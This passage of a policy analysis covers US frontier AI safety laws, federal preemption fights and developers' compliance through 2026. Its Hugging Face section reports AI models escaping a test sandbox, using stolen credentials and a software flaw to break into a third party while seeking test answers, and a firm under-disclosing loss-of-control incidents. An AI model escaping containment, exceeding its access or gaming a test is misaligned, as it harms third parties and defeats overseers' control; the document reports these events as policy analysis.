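Opposition to preemption was weaker than the lopsided vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to strike the measure. On the Senate floor, he partly blamed "outside interests" for the deal's failure and said Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement". Andrews counted four Republican senators who had opposed the moratorium from the start of the Senate debate. If those four had joined all 47 non-Republican senators, the amendment would have had 51 votes, just enough to pass. Most of the other Republicans probably voted for the amendment because the moratorium was already lost and they did not want to be on record defending it.

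Still, opposition was broad outside the Senate. The law firm blog Inside Privacy reports that 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed Cruz's proposal. 520 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, signed a letter against the moratorium. Another attempt at a blanket ban would have faced many of the same opponents.

The public arguments over the moratorium were mostly about children, deepfakes, artists, jobs and states' rights. Few of the objections that decided the vote concerned tests or audits of frontier models. A bill that preempted only the frontier safety laws could have avoided most of those objections, and later proposals in Congress would have to be judged separately. Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said right after the defeat that he would keep working for preemption.

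In July 2025, a developer had good reason to raise its estimate of q, the chance that a state duty would survive, but little reason to treat survival as certain. Faegre Drinker's *States Stay in the Driver's Seat* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, advised AI developers to keep tracking new state laws, which costs far less than hiring an auditor.

### What developers wanted, and whether they changed their testing

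OpenAI and Google had both asked for federal preemption before the moratorium was proposed. In its March 2025 submission to the White House on a national AI action plan, OpenAI proposed relief from state AI bills for developers who cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. In its own submission, Google asked for federal law to preempt state laws on frontier models.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before Cruz's committee on May 8. He said it would be very difficult to comply with 50 different sets of rules, and he supported a single, light-touch federal approach. His testimony clearly supported preemption, but it was less clear that it supported the moratorium the House passed two weeks later, which would have removed state rules without adding a federal approach.

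Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposed the moratorium in a *New York Times* essay on June 5. He argued that ten years was far too long given how fast AI was advancing, and that a ban without a federal plan would leave both states and Congress unable to respond. He proposed a national standard that would require frontier developers to publish how they test their models and how they limit the risks. He accepted that such a standard could eventually replace state laws.

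The two companies therefore disagreed mainly about what should come first. OpenAI would accept the removal of state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the government, while Anthropic wanted a binding federal rule beforehand. The proposal also suited Anthropic, which already published a framework and test results and would have had little new to build. This fits the earlier point that a company can gain from being ready while a rule is undecided, but it does not show that Anthropic built its testing program for that purpose.

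Technology trade groups leaned toward a pause. One of them, TechNet, argued that a pause would help Congress work with the industry on a national framework, according to Andrews. A trade group's position does not reliably indicate any one member's plans, particularly when the largest AI developers disagree.

The episode is a poor test of whether doubt about preemption delays or speeds up outside testing, because developers had little state-mandated work to delay. No state required external evaluations or audits, and the one pending bill that clearly required a yearly audit had stalled in April. The dispute over the moratorium also lasted only about seven weeks. Even a developer that expected New York's bill to become law could wait for the governor's decision before doing anything specific to New York.

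Developers were testing their models during these weeks, but for reasons other than state law. Bommasani and colleagues describe results that companies reported in early 2025. OpenAI wrote in April that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. It did so under its own published policy, and no state law would have required it.

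Developers schedule most tests around model releases, so a test's timing before or after the vote does not show that the moratorium affected it. Attributing a change in outside testing to the moratorium would require more specific evidence, such as a contract with an evaluator that a company postponed in May and revived in July, citing Congress in its explanation.

### The California report and its case for outside checks

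While the Senate was debating the moratorium, California was preparing to legislate again. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had sought policy recommendations from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Fortune (2024) reported that Li had been a vocal opponent of SB 1047 and ran an AI startup that had raised $230 million. The group published its final report on June 17, 2025.

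Bommasani and colleagues do not endorse or oppose any bill. They recommend what they call "trust but verify", in which developers publish information about their models and outsiders check it. They argue that publication alone is not enough because developers don't fully understand the risks of their own models and so can't disclose all of them.

The paper gives several reasons to involve outsiders. Thousands of people are willing to look for flaws, far more than any company employs. Outsiders also come from a wider range of places and professions, so they may notice harms that developers overlook. People with no commercial or contractual ties to a developer have less reason to play down what they find. According to the paper, companies would also compete harder on safety if customers and rivals could see verified results.

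Much of the supporting evidence comes from other industries. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research on their products, and energy companies had internal evidence of climate risks while the public debate continued without it. These examples show why a company's own account of its risks may need checking, but not how well outside checks would work for AI. The methods are new, and the paper acknowledges that AI evaluations still lack the rigor of more established fields.

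One practical obstacle is that companies' terms of service often prohibit the kind of probing that safety research requires, so an independent researcher who reports a flaw risks losing an account or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbor, meaning legal protection for good-faith testing similar to what people who look for security flaws in software have. Bommasani and colleagues support the idea and also want companies to disclose how much time and access outside evaluators had before a release, who paid them and whether they were free to publish.

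The report makes a stronger case for independent research on models than for the annual audits in the state bills. Bommasani and colleagues value third parties because they have no contract with the developer, and they call contractors "second-party". An auditor that a company hires every year has a contract with it, even if the law bars other financial ties. A compliance auditor also reads documents, while most of the benefits the report describes come from many people testing the model itself. The report mentions certified auditors as one possible audience for confidential information, but this is a small part of its argument.

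On July 16, two weeks after the Senate vote, an Assembly committee considered SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047 by the same author, Scott Wiener. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) proposed requiring yearly third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. It presented the audits as a way to carry out the report's recommendations on third-party assessment, although those recommendations were largely about testing the models themselves.

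The audits would not have begun until 2030, to give what the committee called the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. Another California bill pending that summer would have required AI auditors to enroll with the state, starting in 2027, before performing any audit required by state law, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*. Legislators evidently worried that there would be too few qualified auditors, and a shortage would make waiting riskier for developers.

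Even so, the 2030 date gave developers little reason to act in 2025. A company that needed a year to prepare could have waited until January 2029 to start, and by then it would have known much more about both the state law and what Congress would do. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, and the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups opposed it unless legislators amended it. The legislature removed the audit duty before Newsom signed the bill that September.

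## September 2025 to 2026: the California and New York laws and how developers complied

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, three months after the Senate rejected the moratorium. California became the first state with a statute written specifically for frontier AI developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act. By then, legislators in both states had dropped, or agreed to drop, the duties that would have required the most work from developers.

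### What the California law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a large frontier developer's framework must cover. They include the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of third parties to assess risks, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer decides what to promise on each subject. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The statute does not forbid changes that weaken a promise, so a developer that finds one of its tests too expensive can drop it if it publishes a justification.

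Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including models it has not released. These summaries are confidential. A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what it left out and keep the full text for five years. An outside auditor would want much the same records, so a developer that complies in California already holds part of what an audit would require.

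A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't need a framework or have to publish test results. The threshold of 10^26 operations includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A dangerous model may need less computing power as training becomes more efficient, so the Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, though only the legislature can adopt them.

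The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a large developer's compliance with its own framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. It protects whistleblowers among employees who manage safety risks, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports it receives with officers and directors every quarter. Only the attorney general can sue for the law's penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

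SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, 94 days after Newsom signed it. A company that needed more time to prepare would have had to start before knowing whether Newsom would veto the bill, as he had vetoed SB 1047. The largest developers probably did not need more time, because they already published frameworks and system cards.

### New York's rewritten law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. She objected in a memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

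The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) found that New York's statute now closely tracks California's in many respects. The original New York law determined which developers it covered by their computing costs. The amended version uses California's test of $500 million in revenue, as the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explained in advance.

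A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and share enforcement with the state attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The department also has broad power to write regulations. In 2026, developers therefore faced a second source of uncertainty, separate from Congress and the courts, because they did not know what detail the regulations might add to the statute. That gave them a reason to delay work specific to New York until the department clarified its plans.

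A developer that already complied with California's law had little more to do for New York's. It mainly had to speed up its incident reporting and complete New York's own filings, and it had nine months to do so after Hochul signed the final text. Developers could have prepared early during 2026, but an outsider would have had trouble telling whether they had.

### The duties that legislators dropped

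Amendments dated September 5, 2025 removed the audit requirement from SB 53. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing six days later, lists the removal among a series of concessions.

| Provision | SB 53 before the September 2025 amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent compliance audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
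| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
| Power to change who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |

The committee pointed out that the loss of protection for contractors would leave third-party auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its flaws, unprotected if they reported a danger. The law requires developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but it gives those evaluators less protection than the developers' own safety staff.

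New York's bill had already lost its audit requirement when the legislature passed it in June 2025. The final law also has no audit requirement, lacks whistleblower protections, and sets lower fines than the original proposal, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It replaced the June version's ban on unreasonably risky releases with disclosure requirements modeled on California's.

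Neither state's officials cited the federal threat as their reason for changing its bill. The California committee wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and the opposition's letters were about costs, trade secrets and penalties. Hochul said she was concerned about vagueness. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributed the New York changes to pressure from the technology industry. The closest thing to a legal motive is MultiState's observation that New York limited the law to models developed or operated in the state, which may help it survive a court challenge.

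The timing also counts against preemption as the main cause, at least in California. Legislators there dropped the audit two months after the Senate rejected the moratorium, when the federal threat was at a low point. In New York, Hochul signed during a renewed federal campaign, days after the president's December order against state AI laws, and the prospect of preemption may have given the industry more leverage in private. But the annual audit had been removed from New York's bill before the order, so the order cannot explain that change.

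### Where a federal rule could take over

Both laws let state officials accept an equivalent federal rule in place of the state's own incident reporting duty. In California, a developer must first declare that it will follow the federal standard. If it then fails to meet that standard, it also violates California law. The Office of Emergency Services must withdraw its approval if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

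The California office may also approve federal guidance, so a federal agency could supply the substitute without an act of Congress. However, a developer could not use the clause to avoid publishing a framework or a transparency report.

Three other clauses in SB 53 address conflicts with federal law. The act does not apply where federal law preempts it, which would be true without the clause. It also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with the federal government, a narrow exception that could still help a company with defense work. And if a court strikes down one of the act's duties, the others remain in force. A developer estimating the law's chance of survival therefore has to assess each duty separately, because a court could, for example, strike down the transparency report requirement and leave the incident reporting requirement in force.

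### What developers asked for

OpenAI wanted a much broader federal substitute for state compliance than it got. In a letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), the company's chief global affairs officer asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice, or entered a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the European code, and it had already committed to evaluations by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so its proposal would have left it with almost no additional work to comply with California's law.

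Lehane argued that federal evaluators can use sensitive information and national security expertise that a state lacks. This is a good reason to leave some tests of dangerous capabilities to the federal government, but a weaker reason to waive SB 53, which mostly requires publication and reporting. A state can check whether a company has published a document without classified knowledge. The proposal would also have accepted a developer's signature, whereas the final law requires the developer to meet the equivalent standard.

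Accounts of OpenAI's position on the bill differ. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the company lobbied against it. The privacy professionals' association IAPP, citing Politico, reported that OpenAI and Meta did not oppose it publicly, and *Landmark laws for AI transparency* (Shen and Lim) describes the two companies' stance as soft support with a warning about a patchwork of state rules. Lehane's letter falls between these accounts, since it neither names SB 53 nor asks for a veto but proposes an exemption that would have freed OpenAI from the law's requirements. Meanwhile, OpenAI, Meta and Google were all pressing for federal legislation to block state AI laws, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

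Anthropic endorsed SB 53. In a letter that the Assembly committee reproduced, the company said it would prefer federal regulation but that AI would not "wait for consensus in Washington". It said the bill would formalize what it and many other frontier developers already did. Its main argument was that without a law, developers with more powerful models would face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to keep up with rivals.

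For a developer that already publishes its tests, a law adds little cost and stops less careful competitors from saving money by publishing nothing. The formula for building early leaves out this benefit. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to support SB 53 in addition to its stated safety reasons. Such a company also has little reason to reduce its preparations when the law's survival is in doubt, since it was doing most of the work before the law existed.

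Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and they called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive. They also objected to the revenue threshold, arguing that a small company can build a dangerous model. OpenAI, by contrast, had asked for an exemption for smaller developers. Legislators kept the threshold and did not grant the correction period.

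OpenAI's position changed considerably after the law took effect. In June 2026 it published a blueprint for a federal framework that would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into national law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Lehane presented those three laws as steps toward a common baseline (*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane 2026). In September he called for mandatory national requirements and promised to support state legislation until Congress acts (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane 2026).

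If Congress copied the state duties in this way, developers would keep most of their compliance work and would only have to report to a different office. A company that expected this could reasonably expect its spending on California compliance not to be wasted, even if it thought California's law would not last.

### Complying while the law was under threat

From January 1, 2026, the law required frontier developers to publish a framework, so delaying it was illegal. Coal plant owners, by contrast, could put off buying scrubbers because the sulfur rule had not yet started. Developers' conduct in 2026 can therefore show whether the threat of preemption led them to neglect an existing duty, but not whether they would prepare early for a future one.

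Several developers already had most of the capacity they needed to comply. In its letter, Anthropic cited its system cards and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it evaluates and limits risks as its models become more capable. It said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had taken similar approaches. For these companies, SB 53 mainly turned voluntary promises into enforceable ones. The legal publication Lawfare expected more change at companies with weaker practices and named xAI, which had drawn criticism for opaque safety testing and for not reporting publicly after its chatbot Grok produced antisemitic content.

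OpenAI judged new models using its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary internal safety policy. In May 2026, it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet regulatory requirements. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, under the new framework, OpenAI promises to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI assigns the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and each tier has its own safeguards.

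OpenAI told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices match particular regulations. By that account, the newer document restates existing policy, but on paper it adds an assessment for loss of control. The Preparedness Framework has none, according to the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. The newer document also covers manipulation, which California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention, so OpenAI probably wrote it to satisfy other rules too, most likely the European code.

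OpenAI published the document more than four months after SB 53 took effect and five months after the president ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws. A company that expected SB 53 to stop applying soon would have had little reason to publish new promises that the state could enforce. This suggests that doubt about the law did not stop OpenAI from doing inexpensive paperwork. The evidence is modest, since Europe gave the company a separate reason to write the document.

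SB 53 is even less likely to explain outside testing, which it does not require. OpenAI committed to federal evaluations before Newsom signed the bill, and those evaluations would be useful to the company even without the law.

### Two accusations against OpenAI

The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 on two occasions. The group had supported the bill, so it had an interest in seeing the law enforced.

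The Midas Project made the first accusation in February 2026, about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's policy called for special safeguards against deception, sabotage and similar behavior in models with high cybersecurity risk. The model reached that risk level, and the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the policy, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the model's safety report.

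An ambiguous framework gives a developer limited protection under SB 53. The law's exception for reasonable, good-faith statements applies to the ban on misleading statements, but not to the separate penalty for failing to follow a framework. A court would still have to decide what the framework required, and it could treat an honest misunderstanding as a less severe violation with a smaller penalty. The dispute gives developers a reason to write narrower and more precise promises, which would make violations easier to identify but could also commit developers to less testing.

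In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 as a preview in June and in full in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini found that the system cards for these models gave no risk tiers and had no sections on the four categories in the new framework. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53 and cited its system cards and safety frameworks.

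The accusation is strongest on loss of control. For cyber risk, OpenAI published an assessment under its other policy, the Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra the highest rating, "critical". It could argue that this gave readers as much information as a tier would have. It cannot make that argument for loss of control if the Preparedness Framework does not cover the subject. The statute requires a large developer to follow its framework and to publish summaries of the assessments it makes under that framework. If OpenAI assessed loss of control but did not publish a summary, it broke the reporting duty, and if it never made the assessment, it broke its own framework.

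OpenAI did not cite doubt about SB 53's future as a reason for leaving out the tiers, and by September it was publicly asking for stronger rules. More likely, it ran its releases under the older policy and never brought them into line with the new one. Another possibility is that the small penalty gave the company little reason to take care. Three violations would cost at most $3 million, or 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer.

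Both accusations came from outside the government, as *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted. The paper, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors stricter rules, argued that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that the state would have to depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A compliance auditor would have looked for the kind of gap that the Midas Project says it found. But the audits in the earlier version of SB 53 would not have started until 2030, so keeping them would not have caught these cases.

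### The Hugging Face breach and California's lawsuit

The most serious safety failure of 2026 fell largely outside SB 53. In July, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The models gained access to five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test.

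OpenAI disclosed the breach itself. The breach did not trigger California's disclosure or enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The September 2025 amendments had limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm.

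In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to fill this gap by amending the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. The legislative session was in its last days, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether the amendments could pass in time.

OpenAI was already paying for safeguards of this kind because of the breach, though no state law required them. It said higher security standards had taken "substantial engineering work" and had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Fortune that the proposed rules might be necessary but could also create a "moat" around established developers, because smaller companies would struggle with the cost. OpenAI would gain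 from the law it requested, which would make its rivals build safeguards that it had built for its own reasons.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead opened an investigation of the breach in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. His office also continued to monitor the wider industry's compliance with state law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, California Department of Justice 2026). Cheng (2026) reported the same day in *Rob Bonta* that Bonta's team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well.

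Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says about 700 AI agents took part in an attack that lasted roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. A company spokesman said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the breach.

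The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that harms the community. Xinhua's account of the complaint does not mention SB 53. In September, Forlini reported the maximum penalty under SB 53 but did not report that the state had imposed one on OpenAI. But the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices, so the state could use it to pursue a violation of another statute.

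The older laws suited the case in some ways. SB 53 provides for a fine, while Bonta is also asking the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and take away any profits from the alleged violations. Fines under the older laws are smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, so the state would have to prove 200 violations by each defendant to reach the $1 million that a single violation of SB 53 can cost.

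The duties in SB 53 add to those in other laws, so a developer that follows its own framework can still face a suit like this one. Unfair competition and public nuisance claims apply to every kind of business, so a federal statute that displaced only laws written for AI developers would probably leave those claims in place. Even without SB 53, a developer would need accurate test records to defend its public statements about its tests.

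## December 2025 to December 2026: the executive order against state AI laws and its results

In November 2025, while Governor Hochul was still weighing the RAISE Act, President Trump again called for a single federal AI standard, and House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense policy bill. Members often attach unrelated measures to this bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. The budget bill had needed only a simple majority in the Senate, but the defense bill needed 60 votes, so preemption would have required Democratic support. In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise acknowledged that the defense bill would not include preemption, and Congress passed the bill without it.

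Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on December 11, 2025. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) makes it federal policy to seek a "minimally burdensome" national framework and directs agencies to act against state laws that conflict with that policy. An executive order cannot displace state law by itself, so its effect depended on what the agencies did next.

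| Mechanism | Deadline | What happened | Latest confirmed position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | January 10, 2026 | Justice Department set it up on January 9 | The department had backed xAI against Colorado (April) and Minnesota (August) |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | Deadline missed | Unpublished on June 22 |
| Limits on broadband grants | March 11, 2026 | Deadline missed | Still awaited in late September |
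| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Nothing to start the clock | Waiting for Commerce on June 22 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | March 11, 2026 | Proposed on July 1 | Comments closed July 31, with no final version known |

Parts of the order could have affected the frontier safety laws, including SB 53, which is mostly a disclosure law. The order required the Commerce list to include laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and it required the FCC to consider a federal reporting standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. However, the only state law that the order singles out is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

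The order also required White House advisers to draft a legislative proposal that would exempt state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and the states' own use of AI from preemption, but not laws on catastrophic risk. The child safety exemption addressed Senator Blackburn's main objection to the moratorium.

### The list that did not appear

The Commerce list was the most important of the overdue documents because states with listed laws would lose access to some broadband money, and the FCC's 90 days would start when the list came out. The task force could use the list to choose its targets but did not have to wait for it. The Justice Department joined its first case without a list, although Baker Botts had expected Commerce to identify laws first.

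Some websites report that Commerce published the list on time. AI Law Wiki's *News March 11 2026* (2026), a news digest, says the list came out on March 11 and names laws on it. The digest wrongly gives the same date for the FTC's policy statement, which the commission's own notice put out for comment in July. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reports that on March 6 the head of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs the broadband program, had already postponed the guidance on which states might be ineligible.

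Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, wrote on June 22 for the Washington Legal Foundation that Commerce had "yet to publish" either the list or the broadband notice. His account is consistent with NTIA's postponement and the FTC's notice, so the list almost certainly did not appear in March. The digest may have reported the deadline for the list as its publication. Commerce may have released the list later, but the broadband guidance that was supposed to accompany it had still not appeared in late September.

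A developer preparing for New York's law could have learned from the list whether the administration objected to frontier safety laws in general or mainly to laws on discrimination. The March deadline was more than nine months before New York's duties begin on January 1, 2027, so a developer could reasonably have waited for the list before starting work specific to New York. After March, nobody could say when the list would come out. Bernanke argued that uncertainty is a poor reason to delay investment if it will not be resolved soon, and the same reasoning applies to preparing for the law. A developer still waiting in October would have had less than three months to prepare and no better information than in the spring.

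### The threat to broadband money

The funding threat was based on an idea from the Senate moratorium. States with listed laws were to lose their "non-deployment" funds from the $42 billion BEAD program, the money left over after paying for new internet connections. These funds totaled about $21 billion, an average of $375 million for each of the 56 states and territories in the program, which is enough to matter even to a rich state.

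But the administration kept postponing the rules for everyone. Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) reports that in April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick expected a plan within about two months. In a June 11 letter published by Rep. McClain Delaney's office (2026), members of Congress complained that states "still lack the basic guidance" to plan. On June 30, NTIA's administrator, Arielle Roth, promised guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

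In September, NTIA set aside part of the money for another round of internet connections. The next day, it said that further guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). By the end of the month, senators of both parties were pressing for the rest of the money. States without any AI law were waiting for their share just as California was, so repealing a law would not have brought the money sooner.

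California did dispute the federal conditions on its main broadband grant. Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*, reported in November that the state took the money but still wanted to enforce its rules on net neutrality and on companies that must offer basic phone service. The dispute is evidence that California will contest funding conditions, but developers can learn little from it about SB 53 because it concerned telecommunications rules.

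Another funding clause in the order could affect developers more directly. Federal agencies were to consider limiting discretionary grants to states that had no conflicting AI law or that signed a binding agreement not to enforce it while they received the money. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so such an agreement would suspend those penalties. A developer that stopped complying would still be taking a risk, because the duties would remain law and the state might be able to pursue past violations once the grant ended. California's attorney general spent the fall of 2026 investigating and suing OpenAI, which suggests that the state was unlikely to give up enforcement for a grant.

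### The FCC and the FTC

In September 2025, before the order, the FCC asked for comments on whether it could preempt state AI laws, as part of a broader inquiry into obstacles to building communications networks. California's Rob Bonta was among the state attorneys general who told the commission that it lacked this power (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, made the same argument with two allied groups (EPIC, 2026).

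The order called for a separate FCC proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. FCC chairman Brendan Carr later told Congress that the commission would open one and was "open-minded on where that goes", FedScoop reported. In June, the commission was still waiting for the Commerce list. Any standard it adopted would have been open to challenge, because the FCC's powers cover communication by wire and radio, and an AI model may not count as either.

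The FTC went further than the FCC. In April, it said its policy statement on state AI laws would come out very soon, and on July 1 it voted 2 to 0 to propose one. News reports that month covered the proposal, including *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC reasons that consumers expect objective and accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers its AI toward an ideological goal may be deceiving them, even if it does so to comply with a state law. It concludes that such a state law is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with the federal scheme.

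SB 53 and the New York law do not tell developers what answers their models should give. A developer that trains its model to refuse to help with a bioweapon does so under its own framework, which it must publish. The FTC accepts that a company may be able to avoid deception by being truthful about its model's aims, so a duty to publish accurate safety information fits the commission's theory fairly well. An audit of whether the company kept its promises fits even better, since breaking a published promise may deceive consumers.

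The proposal still met resistance. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) and 20 other attorneys general, including those of California, New York and Illinois, filed a comment opposing it. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argued that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC judge which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that the agency cannot preempt state laws that Congress has not preempted.

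The law firm Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* noted that the FTC had framed the proposed statement as guidance. This weakens the statement's preemption claim, because a court does not have to accept an agency's opinion about which state laws its statute displaces. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to a similar claim by the Food and Drug Administration that its drug labeling rules blocked state lawsuits.

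### The Colorado case

The order's clearest success came in court. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered "high-risk" systems, which help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Developers and businesses using these systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The legislature had already postponed these duties to June 30, 2026.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued in federal court on April 9 to block the act. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side about two weeks later. The same day, Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and the court blocked it three days later, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. State legislators then took up a bill to repeal the act and replace it with a narrower law. By July 1 the FTC was calling the act "recently revised", and two weeks later Sequeira's report described the original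 rules as repealed.

Jung counts the case as the task force's first win. It was a win in practice, but it probably set little precedent, because the state agreed to the pause on the day the department entered the case, leaving no time for a contested ruling on whether the act was constitutional. The lawsuit was probably only part of the reason for the act's repeal, since the legislature had been unhappy with the act for some time, as the earlier postponement shows.

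Companies that had put off preparing benefited, because the duties disappeared about two months before they were due to begin, much as Minnesota's coal plants escaped the sulfur rule. A company that had written Colorado impact assessments early lost whatever part of that work the narrower law did not require. This is the only case from the order's first year in which waiting clearly saved money, and the law mainly affected businesses using AI to make decisions about people.

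The Justice Department argued that Colorado had violated the Equal Protection Clause, which limits the government's power to treat people differently because of characteristics such as race or sex. Colorado's act covered unlawful differences in outcomes between groups as well as intentional discrimination, and it exempted uses of AI meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The department could therefore say that the state was pushing companies to consider race and sex, and was allowing them to do so for some purposes but not others.

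None of this applies easily to SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois act, which do not sort people into groups or require equal outcomes. Because these laws sort companies by computing power and revenue, a large developer could complain that a smaller rival with an equally dangerous model has lighter duties. But courts uphold ordinary economic distinctions if the legislature could have had any rational reason for them. Bigger companies can afford the paperwork, and that would almost certainly be reason enough.

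### Who would sue over a frontier safety law

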